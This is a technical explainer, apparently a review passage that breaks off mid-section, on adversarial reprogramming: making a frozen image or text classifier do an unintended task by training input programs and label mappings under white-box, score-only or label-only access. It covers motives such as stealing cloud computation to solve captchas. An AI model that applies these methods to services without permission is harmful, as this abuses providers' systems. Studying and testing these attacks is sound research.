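# Adversarial reprogramming of neural network classifiers: white-box and black-box attack methods

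## What reprogramming a classifier means and what the attacker can see

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that makes a trained machine-learning model perform a task its makers never trained it for. The usual target is a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. A classifier's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that its makers adjust during training. The attacker leaves these parameters unchanged and alters only the inputs and how the outputs are interpreted.

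Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, introduced the attack and gave the definition that later work still uses. Let $f$ be the target model, which performs its original task, and let $g$ be the new task, which the attacker wants done. The attacker needs two further functions. An input function $h_f$ turns an input $\tilde{x}$ of the new task into something that the target model accepts. An output function $h_g$ turns the model's answer into an answer to the new task. The attack succeeds if

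$$h_g(f(h_f(\tilde{x}))) = g(\tilde{x}).$$

Working from the inside out, the formula translates the input, runs the unchanged model on it, and translates the model's output back. The input function, once trained, is the adversarial program. For a classifier, the output function is just a label mapping, a rule that converts the model's labels into labels for the attacker's task.

The equals sign describes the ideal case. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) uses an approximation sign in the same composition, which is closer to practice because a reprogrammed classifier makes mistakes like any other. The letters also vary between papers. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) keeps the three-part structure but uses $g$ for the input function.

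In the simplest demonstration of 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to count squares. They generated images 36 pixels on a side, with one to ten white squares at random points of a grid, and put each in the middle of an image of 299 by 299 pixels. The adversarial program filled the frame around the squares with a pattern of coloured pixels, the same for every image. The label mapping assigned the first ten ImageNet classes, in order, to the numbers one to ten, so "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten. The classes do not need to be related to the numbers. With the right frame, each of the six networks tested counted correctly on more than 97% of the test images.

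### Two neighbours: adversarial examples and transfer learning

An ordinary adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Security Matters* (Li, Li et al., 2018), a survey of the field, describes the usual form, in which the attacker starts from an input $x$ and looks for an $x'$ so close to it that a person sees no difference, yet the model's answer changes. The attacker may accept any wrong answer or want a particular one, which has to be chosen in advance for each input. In reprogramming, the attacker does not know the answers and uses the model to get them.

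It would be a mistake to locate the difference in the fact that one adversarial program serves for many inputs. Earlier attacks had that property too. Elsayed and colleagues cite a patch that makes many image models report a toaster whenever it is in view. But the patch only ever yields "toaster". An adversarial program has to yield different answers for different inputs, and the right ones. Nor does the alteration have to be small, since the attacker prepares and sends the image and there may be nobody else to deceive. (Elsayed and colleagues did manage to hide a program and its data inside an ordinary photograph, at some cost in accuracy.)

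There is a mathematical side to this. Take a linear model, which multiplies every number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that its input consists of the new task's data $\tilde{x}$ and a fixed program $\theta$, side by side. Its output is then

$$v_{\tilde{x}}^{\top}\tilde{x} + v_{\theta}^{\top}\theta,$$

where $v_{\tilde{x}}$ and $v_{\theta}$ are the weights on the two parts. The second term is the same number for every $\tilde{x}$. So the program can push the model towards one class for all inputs alike, but it cannot change what the model does with the data. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that reprogramming needs a model in which program and data interact nonlinearly, as they do in a deep network. Ordinary adversarial examples need less: attacks that treat the network as if it were linear already cause high error rates.

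Transfer learning is also related to reprogramming. It too adapts a model trained for one task to another, typically by retraining the last few layers on new data. Reprogramming differs in that it must leave the model's parameters unchanged. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* that an outsider who can only send inputs to a cloud service cannot retrain its layers, so transfer learning in the usual sense is not an option. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, present reprogramming as a kind of transfer learning, which is reasonable if the term is defined by purpose.

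A reprogrammed classifier still only classifies. The attacker gains no control over the computer that runs it, although the word "reprogramming" might suggest otherwise.

### Motives, hostile and otherwise

Elsayed and colleagues give two main reasons to reprogram a classifier. One is to steal computation. In their example, an attacker reprograms the image classifier behind a cloud photo service to solve captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and can then open accounts for sending spam. The other is to make a provider's model do work that the provider's rules forbid. Neekhara and colleagues give the same two reasons.

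Theft benefits the attacker only if the adversarial program takes less computation than a classifier for the new task would. Neekhara and colleagues rejected using a full machine-translation model to turn the new task's sentences into inputs for the target model, because training and running such a translator would take about as much computation as a new classifier. The square-counting attack takes very little computation to run, because the attacker just adds a fixed pattern to an image and looks up a label.

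Both papers describe these abuses as possibilities. Elsayed and colleagues experimented on publicly available networks, and Neekhara and colleagues on classifiers they had trained themselves.

The same technique also has legitimate uses, under the name of model reprogramming. Tsai and colleagues used ImageNet classifiers to detect autism, diabetic eye disease and skin cancer from medical data, where labelled examples are scarce. They also paid to query two commercial image-recognition services, which they reprogrammed for the autism task at a total cost of under 24 US dollars. *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), argues that the sensitivity to inputs that makes a network easy to fool also makes it easy to reuse. Reprogramming is attractive because the amount the user has to train grows with the size of the new task's inputs and outputs, and hardly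 at all with the size of the model. The survey groups reprogramming with prompt tuning (training extra inputs for a language model's inner layers) and in-context learning (putting worked examples in the prompt), and rightly notes that researchers use these names inconsistently.

Current work treats the open use of reprogramming as normal. *You Only Reprogram Once* (2026) is about adapting image models faster. *REFINE* (2025) uses reprogramming to defend against backdoors, hidden triggers that someone has planted in a model. *ReproMIA* (2026) returns to using it as an attack, to find out whether a given record was part of a model's training data. The mechanics are much the same in all three, and whether a use counts as an attack depends largely on permission.

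### What training needs: loss, gradient and token

An adversarial program starts as arbitrary numbers, and training improves them step by step. For that the attacker needs a measure of how wrong the reprogrammed model currently is. This measure is the loss. The standard choice for classifiers is cross-entropy. A neural classifier normally ends in a step that turns its internal scores into one probability per class, and for a single example the cross-entropy is

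$$-\log(\text{probability of the correct class}).$$

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. At 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. In reprogramming, the correct class is the one that the label mapping has paired with the right answer. For an image with three squares, the loss depends on the probability the model gives to "white shark".

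The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for every number the attacker can adjust. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases, so changing every number slightly in the direction opposite to its entry's sign lowers the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, starts from the loss and works back through the network layer by layer, using the chain rule. A model's developers use it to adjust the parameters. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and continues the calculation back to the adversarial program at the input. The attacker must know the parameters to do this, because each layer's contribution to the gradient depends on them.

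Text adds a difficulty because it is discrete. A text classifier receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words or single characters, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Neekhara and colleagues used, among others, a surname classifier with a vocabulary of 90 characters and a film-review classifier with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make the word "city" slightly more like "university". Because there is no small step between words, gradients can't pass through the choice of word, even if the attacker has every parameter. Neekhara and colleagues therefore use Gumbel-Softmax, a differentiable approximation that replaces the choice of one word with a weighted blend of many.

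### Three levels of access

How an attacker can train a program depends on their access to the target model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters. With score access, they can only send the model inputs, called queries, and see its outputs, which include a confidence for every class. With label-only access, they see only the predicted class for each query.

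| Access | What the attacker receives from one query | Training method | Who used it for reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | A confidence for each class and, by backpropagation, the gradient of the loss | Gradient descent; for text, with Gumbel-Softmax | Elsayed and colleagues (images), Neekhara and colleagues (text) |
| Score access | A confidence for each class | Zeroth-order optimisation: perturb the program at random and estimate the gradient from the change in loss | Tsai and colleagues (images) |
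| Label-only access | The predicted class | REINFORCE: try out sampled inputs and make the ones that earned a reward more likely | Neekhara and colleagues (text) |

A method for a lower row also works in a higher one because the attacker can ignore the extra information, though doing so is wasteful.

Suppose that the squares image shows three squares, and that the model gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.50 and "white shark" 0.30. The attacker changes the program slightly, and "white shark" rises to 0.35 while "ostrich" stays in front. With score access, the attacker sees the loss drop from 1.20 to 1.05 and knows that the change helped. With labels alone, they see "ostrich" both times and cannot tell whether it helped. With white-box access, they don't need to guess at changes, because the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each of the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image.

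The literature uses "black-box" for both score access and label-only access. Neekhara and colleagues mean that the attacker can query for labels "and not the class probabilities", while Tsai and colleagues mean that each query returns a full vector of confidence scores. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapt commercial services in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*. They assume the service returns probabilities and call this the "most constrained access scenario", which leaves out services that return only a label. Readers therefore need to know what the queries returned when a paper claims that black-box reprogramming works on a model, because success with scores does not show that labels would have been enough.

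Papers also sometimes misclassify the access that each other's attacks require. Tsai and colleagues write that the text attack of Neekhara and colleagues still assumes white-box access, although that paper also has a label-only attack. Ye and colleagues distinguish "hard-label" models, which expose only a class, from "logit-exposing" ones, which expose the raw scores. But their examples of hard-label reprogramming include the 2018 image attack and the work of Tsai and colleagues, which relied on gradients and scores for training. The term there seems to describe what the finished system passes to its label mapping, rather than what the attacker saw during training.

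An attacker with label-only access may still know other things about the model. Neekhara and colleagues assume the attacker knows the target model's vocabulary, which the owner of a real service may not publish.

To test whether a model can be reprogrammed, a tester first chooses a form for the adversarial program and a label mapping, which determine what there is to train. The tester then trains the program with whichever method the available access permits. If the model returns only labels, training also has to be stabilized, and Neekhara and colleagues report that REINFORCE took careful tuning before it worked at all. Even if accuracy is good, the tester still needs to check how much the target model contributes, because a program with enough capacity might solve the new task with little help from it.

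## Translating the new task's inputs and labels

An adversarial program for images is a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to every input. Elsayed and colleagues define the pattern as

$$P = \tanh(W \odot M),$$

and the image that goes to the target model as

$$X_{adv} = \tilde{X} + P.$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ is the new task's small image, set in an otherwise empty image of the size the target model accepts. $W$ holds the numbers that training adjusts, one for each pixel and colour channel, so it has $n \times n \times 3$ entries for a model whose images are $n$ pixels wide. $M$ is a mask of the same size, with 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, the same range as the rescaled pixel values on which the ImageNet classifiers trained. Since tanh(0) is 0, the pattern is 0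 wherever the mask is 0, so the small image reaches the model unaltered.

In the square-counting attack, the mask switches off 36 × 36 × 3 = 3,888 of the 268,203 entries, leaving 264,315 to train. The attack would also work without a mask. Elsayed and colleagues used one mainly so that readers could distinguish the program from the data.

The frame takes up space that the image could have filled. Tsai and colleagues used the same formula on skin photographs of about 450 by 600 pixels, which they shrank to 64 by 64 before embedding, keeping about 1.5% of the original pixels. Later methods often use a thinner frame or none. In *You Only Reprogram Once*, the image fills 192 of the 224 pixels in each direction, and the border around it has 39,936 entries. The alternative to a frame is a "watermark", a pattern laid over the whole image.

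Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, tested both a frame and a watermark on the same ImageNet classifier. With the same label-mapping method, average accuracy over twelve new tasks was 40.6% with the frame and 43.2% with the watermark, but the difference varied widely by task. Accuracy with the watermark was higher on traffic signs (76.8% versus 52.0%) and lower on flowers (23.2% versus 27.9%). The watermarked images also filled the model's whole input, whereas small images inside a frame stayed small, so the overlay may not account for all of the gain on traffic signs.

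### Why an added pattern cannot reprogram a linear model

A program added to the image, like one placed beside the data, can only shift a linear model's output by the same constant for every input. Suppose the model outputs 2 for image A and 5 for image B, and positive outputs mean "yes". A program that subtracts 3 changes these outputs to −1 and 2, so A becomes a "no". This has the same effect as moving the cut-off from 0 to 3. No program can raise A's output above B's, because the original weights determine the order of the images.

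Elsayed and colleagues note that in a deep network, too, the pattern amounts to changing the constants of the first layer. But a typical deep network sets negative values to zero after each layer, so a constant shift changes which units are active for each image, and therefore which of the later weights act on the data.

The claim that a linear model cannot be reprogrammed is slightly too strong when the model has many classes. The model computes one weighted sum per class, and an added pattern may shift each sum by a different constant. With enough freedom, an attacker could lower the sums for 998 of 1,000 classes so far that the model only ever predicts one of the other two. There are 499,500 such pairs, and one might happen to suit the new task, but the attacker can't create a comparison that the model does not already contain. Ye and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of possible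 labellings. With $p$ adjustable numbers and $K$ original classes, added patterns can make a linear model label $m$ inputs in at most $(1 + mK(K-1))^p$ different ways. The bound does not show whether any of these labellings is useful.

### A table of words for text

An attacker cannot add a pattern to a sentence. The program of Neekhara and colleagues replaces each token of the new task with a token from the target model's vocabulary, and the neighbouring tokens influence the choice. The program is a table $\theta$ of size $k \times |V_T| \times |V_S|$. The context size $k$ is the number of input tokens that bear on each output token, $|V_T|$ is the size of the new task's vocabulary, and $|V_S|$ is the size of the target model's. For an odd $k$, let $r = (k-1)/2$ be the number of neighbours on each side. Then, for position $i$ in a sequence with input tokens $t$ and output tokens $s$,

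$$h_i = \sum_{d=-r}^{r} \theta_d[t_{i+d}], \qquad \pi_i = \text{softmax}(h_i), \qquad s_i \sim \pi_i.$$

With $k = 5$, $r$ is 2, and the sum runs over the token at position $i$, the two before it and the two after it. Each $\theta_d[t]$ is a row of numbers, one for every word in the target model's vocabulary. A token has five such rows, one for each position it can have in the window. Adding the matching row for each of the five tokens gives $h_i$, which holds a score for every possible output word. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last step draws one word at random with these probabilities.

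The word at each position is drawn independently of the others. The program does nothing to make the output grammatical, and the output doesn't need to be, since only the classifier processes it.

The size of the table depends mostly on the two vocabularies. Neekhara and colleagues used three new tasks: sorting surnames by language (Names-5, with five languages), sorting questions by the kind of answer they ask for (Questions), and telling positive from negative Arabic tweets. As target models they used classifiers for questions, for surnames from 18 languages (Names-18) and for film reviews (IMDB). With $k = 5$ the arithmetic gives these sizes:

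| New task and its vocabulary | Target model's task and vocabulary | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Names-5, 66 characters | Questions, 1,205 words | 397,650 |
| Arabic tweets, 955 words | Names-18, 90 characters | 429,750 |
| Questions, 1,205 words | Names-18, 90 characters | 542,250 |
| Arabic tweets, 955 words | Questions, 1,205 words | 5,753,875 |
| Arabic tweets, 955 words | IMDB, 10,000 words | 47,750,000 |
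| Arabic tweets, 955 words | IMDB, limited to the 1,000 most frequent words | 4,775,000 |

Neekhara and colleagues imposed the limit of 1,000 words in the label-only attack because the attacker has to find good words by trial, and 10,000 options at every position are too many. The full table has nearly 30,000 entries for each of the 1,600 tweets in the training set. But running the program takes much less work than its size suggests, because the attacker only looks up five rows and adds them for each output word. For the question classifier, that means 5 × 1,205 = 6,025 numbers.

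### How much context the program needs

With $k = 1$, the program does not use neighbouring characters, so every "o" draws its word from the same distribution, whether it is in the Korean surname Ryoo or the Dutch surname Houtum. The double "o" in Ryoo only adds a second draw. Neekhara and colleagues varied $k$ for two new tasks on all three of their network types and found accuracy clearly worse at $k = 1$ than at larger values. Accuracy rose with more context, but so did the size of the program, which grows by 79,530 entries per added position in the surname attack. They chose $k = 5$ as a reasonable compromise for their tasks.

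That choice is weak evidence of what would work on other tasks. The surnames in Names-5 have 6.5 letters on average, so a window of five letters covers most of a name. The tweets average 9.7 words, about twice the window. A tester working with longer texts should try several window sizes.

The more context a program has, the more of the new task it can do without the target model. Even with $k = 5$, it chooses each output word by a multinomial logistic regression on five tokens, which is itself a small classification. A full translation model could use the whole surname to identify it as Portuguese, then output whatever word makes the target model return the matching label. The target model would contribute almost nothing, and the translation model would need about as many resources as a new classifier. Limiting the program to a short window and a single sum reduces the resources it needs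 and leaves part of the task to the target model.

### One surname, from letters to language

Neekhara and colleagues print several sequences that their trained program produced for a convolutional network that classifies questions. For the surname Ryoo, the output was "white sport substance animal All off". It has more words than the name has letters, probably because the program also translates the blanks that pad short names. To choose a word for the letter "y", the program adds five rows, one for each position in a window centered on the "y": a blank, "R", "y", "o" and "o". It then draws a word based on the sum.

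The classifier assigned the six words to the class ENTITY, which covers questions about things such as animals and substances. The label mapping pairs ENTITY with Korean, the correct label for Ryoo. Another Korean name, Hong, was also translated into words that included "sport" and "substance", and the classifier assigned them to ENTITY too.

The other classes work in much the same way. The Portuguese names Henriques and Ferreiro became strings containing "Who", which the classifier put in HUMAN, and the Scottish name Murphy became a string containing "world" and "city", which it put in LOCATION. The program evidently uses what the classifier learned about questions. It also makes mistakes. The Polish name Maly became a string that also contained "world", and it was labeled Scottish.

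The argument of Elsayed and colleagues about linear models applies to programs that are added to the data, but not to programs that replace tokens. For example, a simple text classifier might give each word a weight and add the weights up. If the program replaces every "z" with a word of weight 2 and every "o" with a word of weight −1, the attacker has in effect set new weights for the letters of the new task. This works even with $k = 1$. Successful reprogramming of a text model is therefore not evidence that the model combines its inputs nonlinearly.

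### Fixed label mappings and their limits

The simplest label mapping is fixed and pairs each new class with one original class. Neekhara and colleagues hard-coded such a mapping, which requires at least as many original classes as new ones. The film-review classifier has two classes, so it could take on only one of their three new tasks, the Arabic tweets. The question classifier has six, which is enough for five languages. The remaining class, for questions about numbers, is unpaired, so any input assigned to it counts as an error.

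A model with many classes allows more generous pairings. Tsai and colleagues assign several original classes to each new one and average their scores. In their example, "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" together stand for autism:

$$h_{\text{ASD}}(F(X)) = \frac{F_{\text{tench}}(X) + F_{\text{goldfish}}(X) + F_{\text{hammerhead}}(X)}{3},$$

where $F_c(X)$ is the model's confidence in class $c$ and ASD stands for autism spectrum disorder. Scores of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03 would give autism a score of 0.16, to compare with the average of the group that stands for "no autism". They used five ImageNet classes per new class for autism and ten for diabetic eye disease and skin cancer, and accuracy improved as the groups grew. Averaging needs scores. With labels alone, an attacker can still count any of the three fish as "autism".

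The attacker must also decide which original classes to assign to each new class. Tsai and colleagues compared random assignment with assignment by frequency. To assign by frequency, they ran the new task's training data through the target model before any training and counted the classes it predicted. Starting with the most frequently predicted, they assigned each original class to the new class whose examples had most often produced it, until every new class had its set number of original classes. On an ImageNet classifier and their three medical tasks, this raised test accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points over random assignment, whether the attack used gradients or only the model's output scores.

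When they reprogrammed commercial services, however, they used random assignment to avoid paying for the extra queries. Counting would have taken 930 queries, one for each example in their autism training set. On one content-moderation service, that would have cost only about 90 cents, based on the larger of their two training runs there, which cost $23.04 for about 23,800 queries.

### Mappings fitted to the data

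Cai and colleagues write all these mappings as a matrix of weights $\omega$, with a row for each original class and a column for each new one. The score of a new class is the sum of the original scores, each multiplied by its weight in the new class's column. In a one-to-one mapping, every column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Using frequency counts to map each new class to a single original label discards information. Cai and colleagues reprogrammed an ImageNet classifier for a task whose classes include automobiles, trucks and dogs. The best original label for "automobile" was "moving van", but the mapping had already assigned that label to "truck". A picture of a dog scored highly for several breeds at once, but the mapping kept only one of them.

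Their own method, Bayesian-guided label mapping, fills the whole grid. Leaving aside a small correction that avoids division by zero, the weight from original class $a$ to new class $b$ starts out as

$$\frac{\text{training examples of class } b \text{ that the model labels } a}{\text{all training examples that the model labels } a},$$

and a final step rescales each column so that its weights sum to 1. If the model returns "Chihuahua" for 40 training images and 38 of them show dogs, the weight from "Chihuahua" to "dog" starts at 0.95. A variant, BLM+, adds up the probabilities of the model's leading guesses instead of counting only the first.

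The comparison below uses an ImageNet classifier with a trained frame and averages accuracy over twelve image tasks. *You Only Reprogram Once* still used these figures as its baselines in 2026.

| Label mapping | How it assigns classes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | One-to-one, by chance | 27.2% |
| Frequent | One-to-one, from initial predictions | 37.2% |
| Iterative | One-to-one, recounted after every pass through the training data | 40.6% |
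| Bayesian-guided | Weights for all pairs, from predicted labels | 45.3% |
| BLM+ | Weights for all pairs, from the leading probabilities | 46.7% |
| Learned layer | Weights for all pairs, trained by gradient descent | 56.3% |

Switching from random to frequency assignment raises accuracy by 10 points here, at least twice the gain that Tsai and colleagues reported. The gain seems to depend on whether the new task's classes have natural counterparts in ImageNet. For breeds of cats and dogs, accuracy rises from 9.3% to 62.9%, because ImageNet already has classes for many breeds and frequency assignment can match them. The method makes hardly any difference for house numbers (73.5% and 73.1%) or traffic signs. The medical tasks, like house numbers, have no natural counterparts among the ImageNet classes, which may explain the smaller gain that Tsai and colleagues found.

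So high accuracy can have different causes. With the pets, most of the gain comes from discovering that the model already does something close to the new task. The squares are a harder test of reprogramming, because the adversarial program has to produce all of the gain. A learned layer depends least on the program, because the layer is itself a classifier trained on the target model's outputs, with 102,000 weights for a task with 102 kinds of flowers. A claim of reprogramming is therefore hard to judge without knowing which mapping it relied on.

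Updating the mapping during training also improves accuracy, because the predictions change as the program improves. When Cai and colleagues computed the Bayesian weights only once, accuracy fell by less than two points on pets but by about ten on house numbers and traffic signs.

### The best mapping when the model returns only labels

With label-only access, the attacker sees no scores, so the mapping has to send each original label to one new class. Ye and colleagues show that, for a given program, the best mapping sends each label to the new class that is most common among the inputs receiving that label. Suppose the classifier labels 75 vehicles "moving van", of which 45 are trucks and 30 are cars. The label should then map to "truck", and the 30 cars will be misclassified unless the program changes.

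Even with unlimited training data, a reprogrammed classifier can make more errors than the new task makes unavoidable. Ye and colleagues split this excess error into two parts. The first is the loss just described, where inputs of different new classes receive the same original label, and a better program can reduce it. The second arises when the attacker has ruled out the best mapping in advance, for example by insisting on one-to-one pairs, and a less restricted mapping removes it.

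They tested this on networks that recognise handwritten digits and return only the digit. The new task was to tell odd digits from even ones in images rotated by 90 degrees. The program could leave the image alone or choose among four rotations. The mapping could split the digits at a threshold or label each of the ten freely as odd or even. With 3,200 training examples and the simpler of two networks, the error was 43.9% with no rotations and a threshold, 39.8% with only the free mapping, 36.1% with only the rotations, and 1.0% with both. The free mapping helps little while the network misclassifies the rotated digits, and a threshold cannot separate odd from even even if the network classifies every digit correctly.

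The test is small and designed for the purpose, since one of the four rotations undoes the problem and the search can cover every combination. But it shows that the mapping alone can cause an attempt to fail. A more flexible mapping may also need more training examples. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of examples sufficient to find a good combination grows with the capacity of the program plus that of the mapping, although they show that this many are necessary only for one constructed family of tasks.

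Mappings of all these kinds remain in use. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues listed random, frequent, iterative and Bayesian-guided mapping alongside the averaging of Tsai and colleagues. *You Only Reprogram Once* fits its weights to the model's full set of scores in a single pass. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some models need no explicit mapping. A vision-language model compares an image with written descriptions, so the user can supply the names of the new classes directly.

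The label-only attack on text leaves fewer ways to choose the label mapping. Counting initial predictions helps little if the table $\theta$ starts near zero, because all output words are then about equally likely and the predictions barely depend on the input. An attacker could recount as the program improves, since that takes only labels. Neekhara and colleagues kept their mapping fixed, which has the advantage of giving the same output the same reward throughout training.

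## Training with the model's gradients

With white-box access, an attacker can train the adversarial program by gradient descent. For images, Elsayed and colleagues look for the program weights $W$ that minimise

$$-\log p(y^{*} \mid X_{adv}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^{2}.$$

$X_{adv}$ is the new task's image with the program added. The inverse of the label mapping converts the new task's correct label to an original class, $y^{*}$, and $p$ is the probability that the target model assigns to $y^{*}$. The first term is therefore the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

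The second term is a weight penalty, the sum of the squares of all the entries of $W$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. It discourages large entries to reduce overfitting, where a program does well on the training images because it has adapted to their peculiarities. Elsayed and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for counting squares. Even with such a small $\lambda$, the penalty can be large because $W$ has 268,203 entries. If every entry were 0.05, the penalty would be 6.7, nearly as much as the cross-entropy of a model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes (6.9). Anyone who rebuilds the attack should check whether their software sums or averages the squares, since averaging makes the penalty 268,203 times weaker for the same $\lambda$.

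One step of training goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images from the new task, set each in an empty image of the size the model accepts, and add the current pattern $P = \tanh(W \odot M)$.
2. Run the target model on the batch and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss through the unchanged model to the input. This gives $\nabla_{X}$, the rate at which the cross-entropy changes with each pixel value.
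4. Convert this into a gradient for $W$ and average it over the batch.
5. Change $W$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and start again with the next batch.

The chain rule gives the conversion in step 4:

$$\nabla_W = M \odot (1 - P \odot P) \odot \nabla_{X} + 2\lambda W.$$

The mask $M$ stops the cross-entropy from affecting the entries where the small image is placed. The factor $1 - P \odot P$ is the slope of tanh. It equals 1 where the pattern is 0 and about 0.1 where the pattern is 0.95, so pixels close to the limits of the allowed range change slowly. The last term comes from the penalty and pulls every entry towards zero.

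For step 5, Elsayed and colleagues used Adam, a standard optimiser that sets each entry's step size from a running record of its recent gradients. They started with a learning rate, which scales every step, of 0.05. For the counting and digit tasks, they cut it by 4% after every two epochs (passes through the training data).

Reprogramming one network to read handwritten digits took 60,000 training steps of 400 images each, or 24 million passes forward and back through the target model. Reprogramming one to classify small colour photographs took 90 million. An attacker whose only aim is to save computation would have to classify tens of millions of digits before the savings made up for the computation used in training, and a small network that reads digits takes little computation to train anyway.

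### The 2018 results on six networks

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six ImageNet classifiers for three new tasks: counting squares, classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and classifying small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained a separate program for each network and task, and mapped each task's ten answers to ten ImageNet classes. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

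| Target model | Counting squares | MNIST, test images | CIFAR-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93% | 97.53% | 69.11% |
| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.46% | 66.83% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94% | 97.44% | 67.19% |
| ResNet V2, 152 layers | 97.63% | 95.34% | 62.10% |
| ResNet V2, 101 layers | 98.43% | 96.64% | 63.01% |
| ResNet V2, 50 layers | 99.66% | 94.96% | 58.58% |

The counting results, though the most striking, are probably the least informative. Placing one to ten squares in 16 possible positions gives only 58,650 different images. Training on Inception V3 used 20 million randomly generated images, so practically all of the 100,000 test images had already appeared in training. The task is also easy because the squares are identical, so the total brightness of the image gives their number.

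MNIST is a better test because its test images are new to the program. Accuracy on Inception V3 was 97.8% on the training images and 97.5% on the test images, so the program had not just memorised the digits. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 73.1% on the training images and 69.1% on the test images. Elsayed and colleagues compare the CIFAR-10 results to those of ordinary fully connected networks, which lack the structure that helps image classifiers process images. They could not tell whether training failed to find a better program or whether a pattern added to the input can't do any better.

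A more accurate classifier is not necessarily easier to reprogram. After reprogramming, Inception V3 had the highest accuracy on both digits and photographs, although two of the other networks were more accurate on ImageNet (80.2% and 80.4%, against 78.0%).

### What gradient training adds today

Researchers still train image programs by gradient descent, usually with a more flexible label mapping than the one-to-one pairs used in 2018. With a frame and a learned output layer, the small ImageNet network ResNet-18 reaches 72.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a much larger network trained on Instagram photographs reaches 83.4%. *You Only Reprogram Once* cites these figures and questions whether the long training that produced them is necessary.

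One method leaves the program untrained at first. It runs the new task's training images through the target model once and records the average scores for each new class, along with how the scores vary among images of the same class. It then computes a label mapping directly from these statistics, without gradients. The mapping gives most weight to differences between classes when they are large compared with the variation within a class. An optional second stage trains the program by gradient descent for 20 epochs.

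The table compares this with training a program and an output layer together for 200 epochs using gradients. All three columns use ResNet-18 and a watermark.

| New task | Program and output layer trained for 200 epochs | Untrained program, mapping computed in one pass | The same after up to 20 epochs of program training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Flowers | 82.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
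| Traffic signs | 89.5% | 75.9% | 84.5% |
| House numbers | 83.7% | 60.6% | 84.7% |
| Average of twelve tasks | 60.8% | 69.1% | 71.9% |

Training the program does not improve accuracy on flowers or the CIFAR-10 photographs. In 78.6% of the runs in this setting, the untrained program did best on the held-out validation images, so the method kept it. On house numbers, 20 epochs of training raise accuracy by 24 points. Training also improves accuracy on traffic signs, where the long training still gives the best results. These are the two tasks without counterparts among the ImageNet classes, so accuracy depends more on the program.

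The figures in the first column come from an earlier paper, but the comparison is fair in that all the methods enlarge the images to fill the model's input. With a frame, the one-pass method also scores higher (68.6% against 56.3% on ResNet-18, 78.2% against 71.9% on the larger network). Part of that lead may come from the larger size at which it presents the images to the model.

An attacker can also train more than one pattern. In *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025) adapt CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They group the descriptions of the new classes, for example by shape or colour, train one pattern for each group, and weight the results for each class. *You Only Reprogram Once* reports that this method averages 71.4% accuracy over eleven tasks and four versions of CLIP, with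 16 training images per class. The best single-pattern method averages 70.0%, and the one-pass mapping averages 77.2% without training any pattern.

A tester with white-box access should therefore first fit a good label mapping to an untrained program and measure the accuracy. Any accuracy that gradient training then adds comes from the program itself, and on many image tasks this gain is small.

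When the mapping and the program are both changing, the mapping can lag behind the program or change abruptly. *You Only Reprogram Once* holds the mapping fixed during each epoch, then blends 90% of the old mapping with 10% of a newly computed one. Across fourteen tasks with a watermark, this gave 73.9% accuracy, compared with 73.6% for replacing the mapping outright and 73.3% for never changing it. These differences are small, so the choice hardly matters.

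### Why a choice of words has no gradient

A text classifier looks up each word in a table that holds a row of numbers, called an embedding, for every word in its vocabulary. Backpropagation gives gradients for these numbers but not for the choice of word. The attacker can only choose the word, which determines the whole row.

Suppose that the program gives "city" a probability of 0.30 at some position, and that a small change to its table $\theta$ would raise this to 0.31. When the program draws a word, it nearly always draws the same one it would have drawn without the change, so the classifier receives the same input and the loss stays the same. Occasionally the draw switches to another word and the loss jumps. The slope of the loss is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient for $\theta$.

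### How Gumbel-Softmax repairs it

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues used Gumbel-Softmax to address this problem, as they describe in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Sequence Classification Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier version of their paper on text classifiers.

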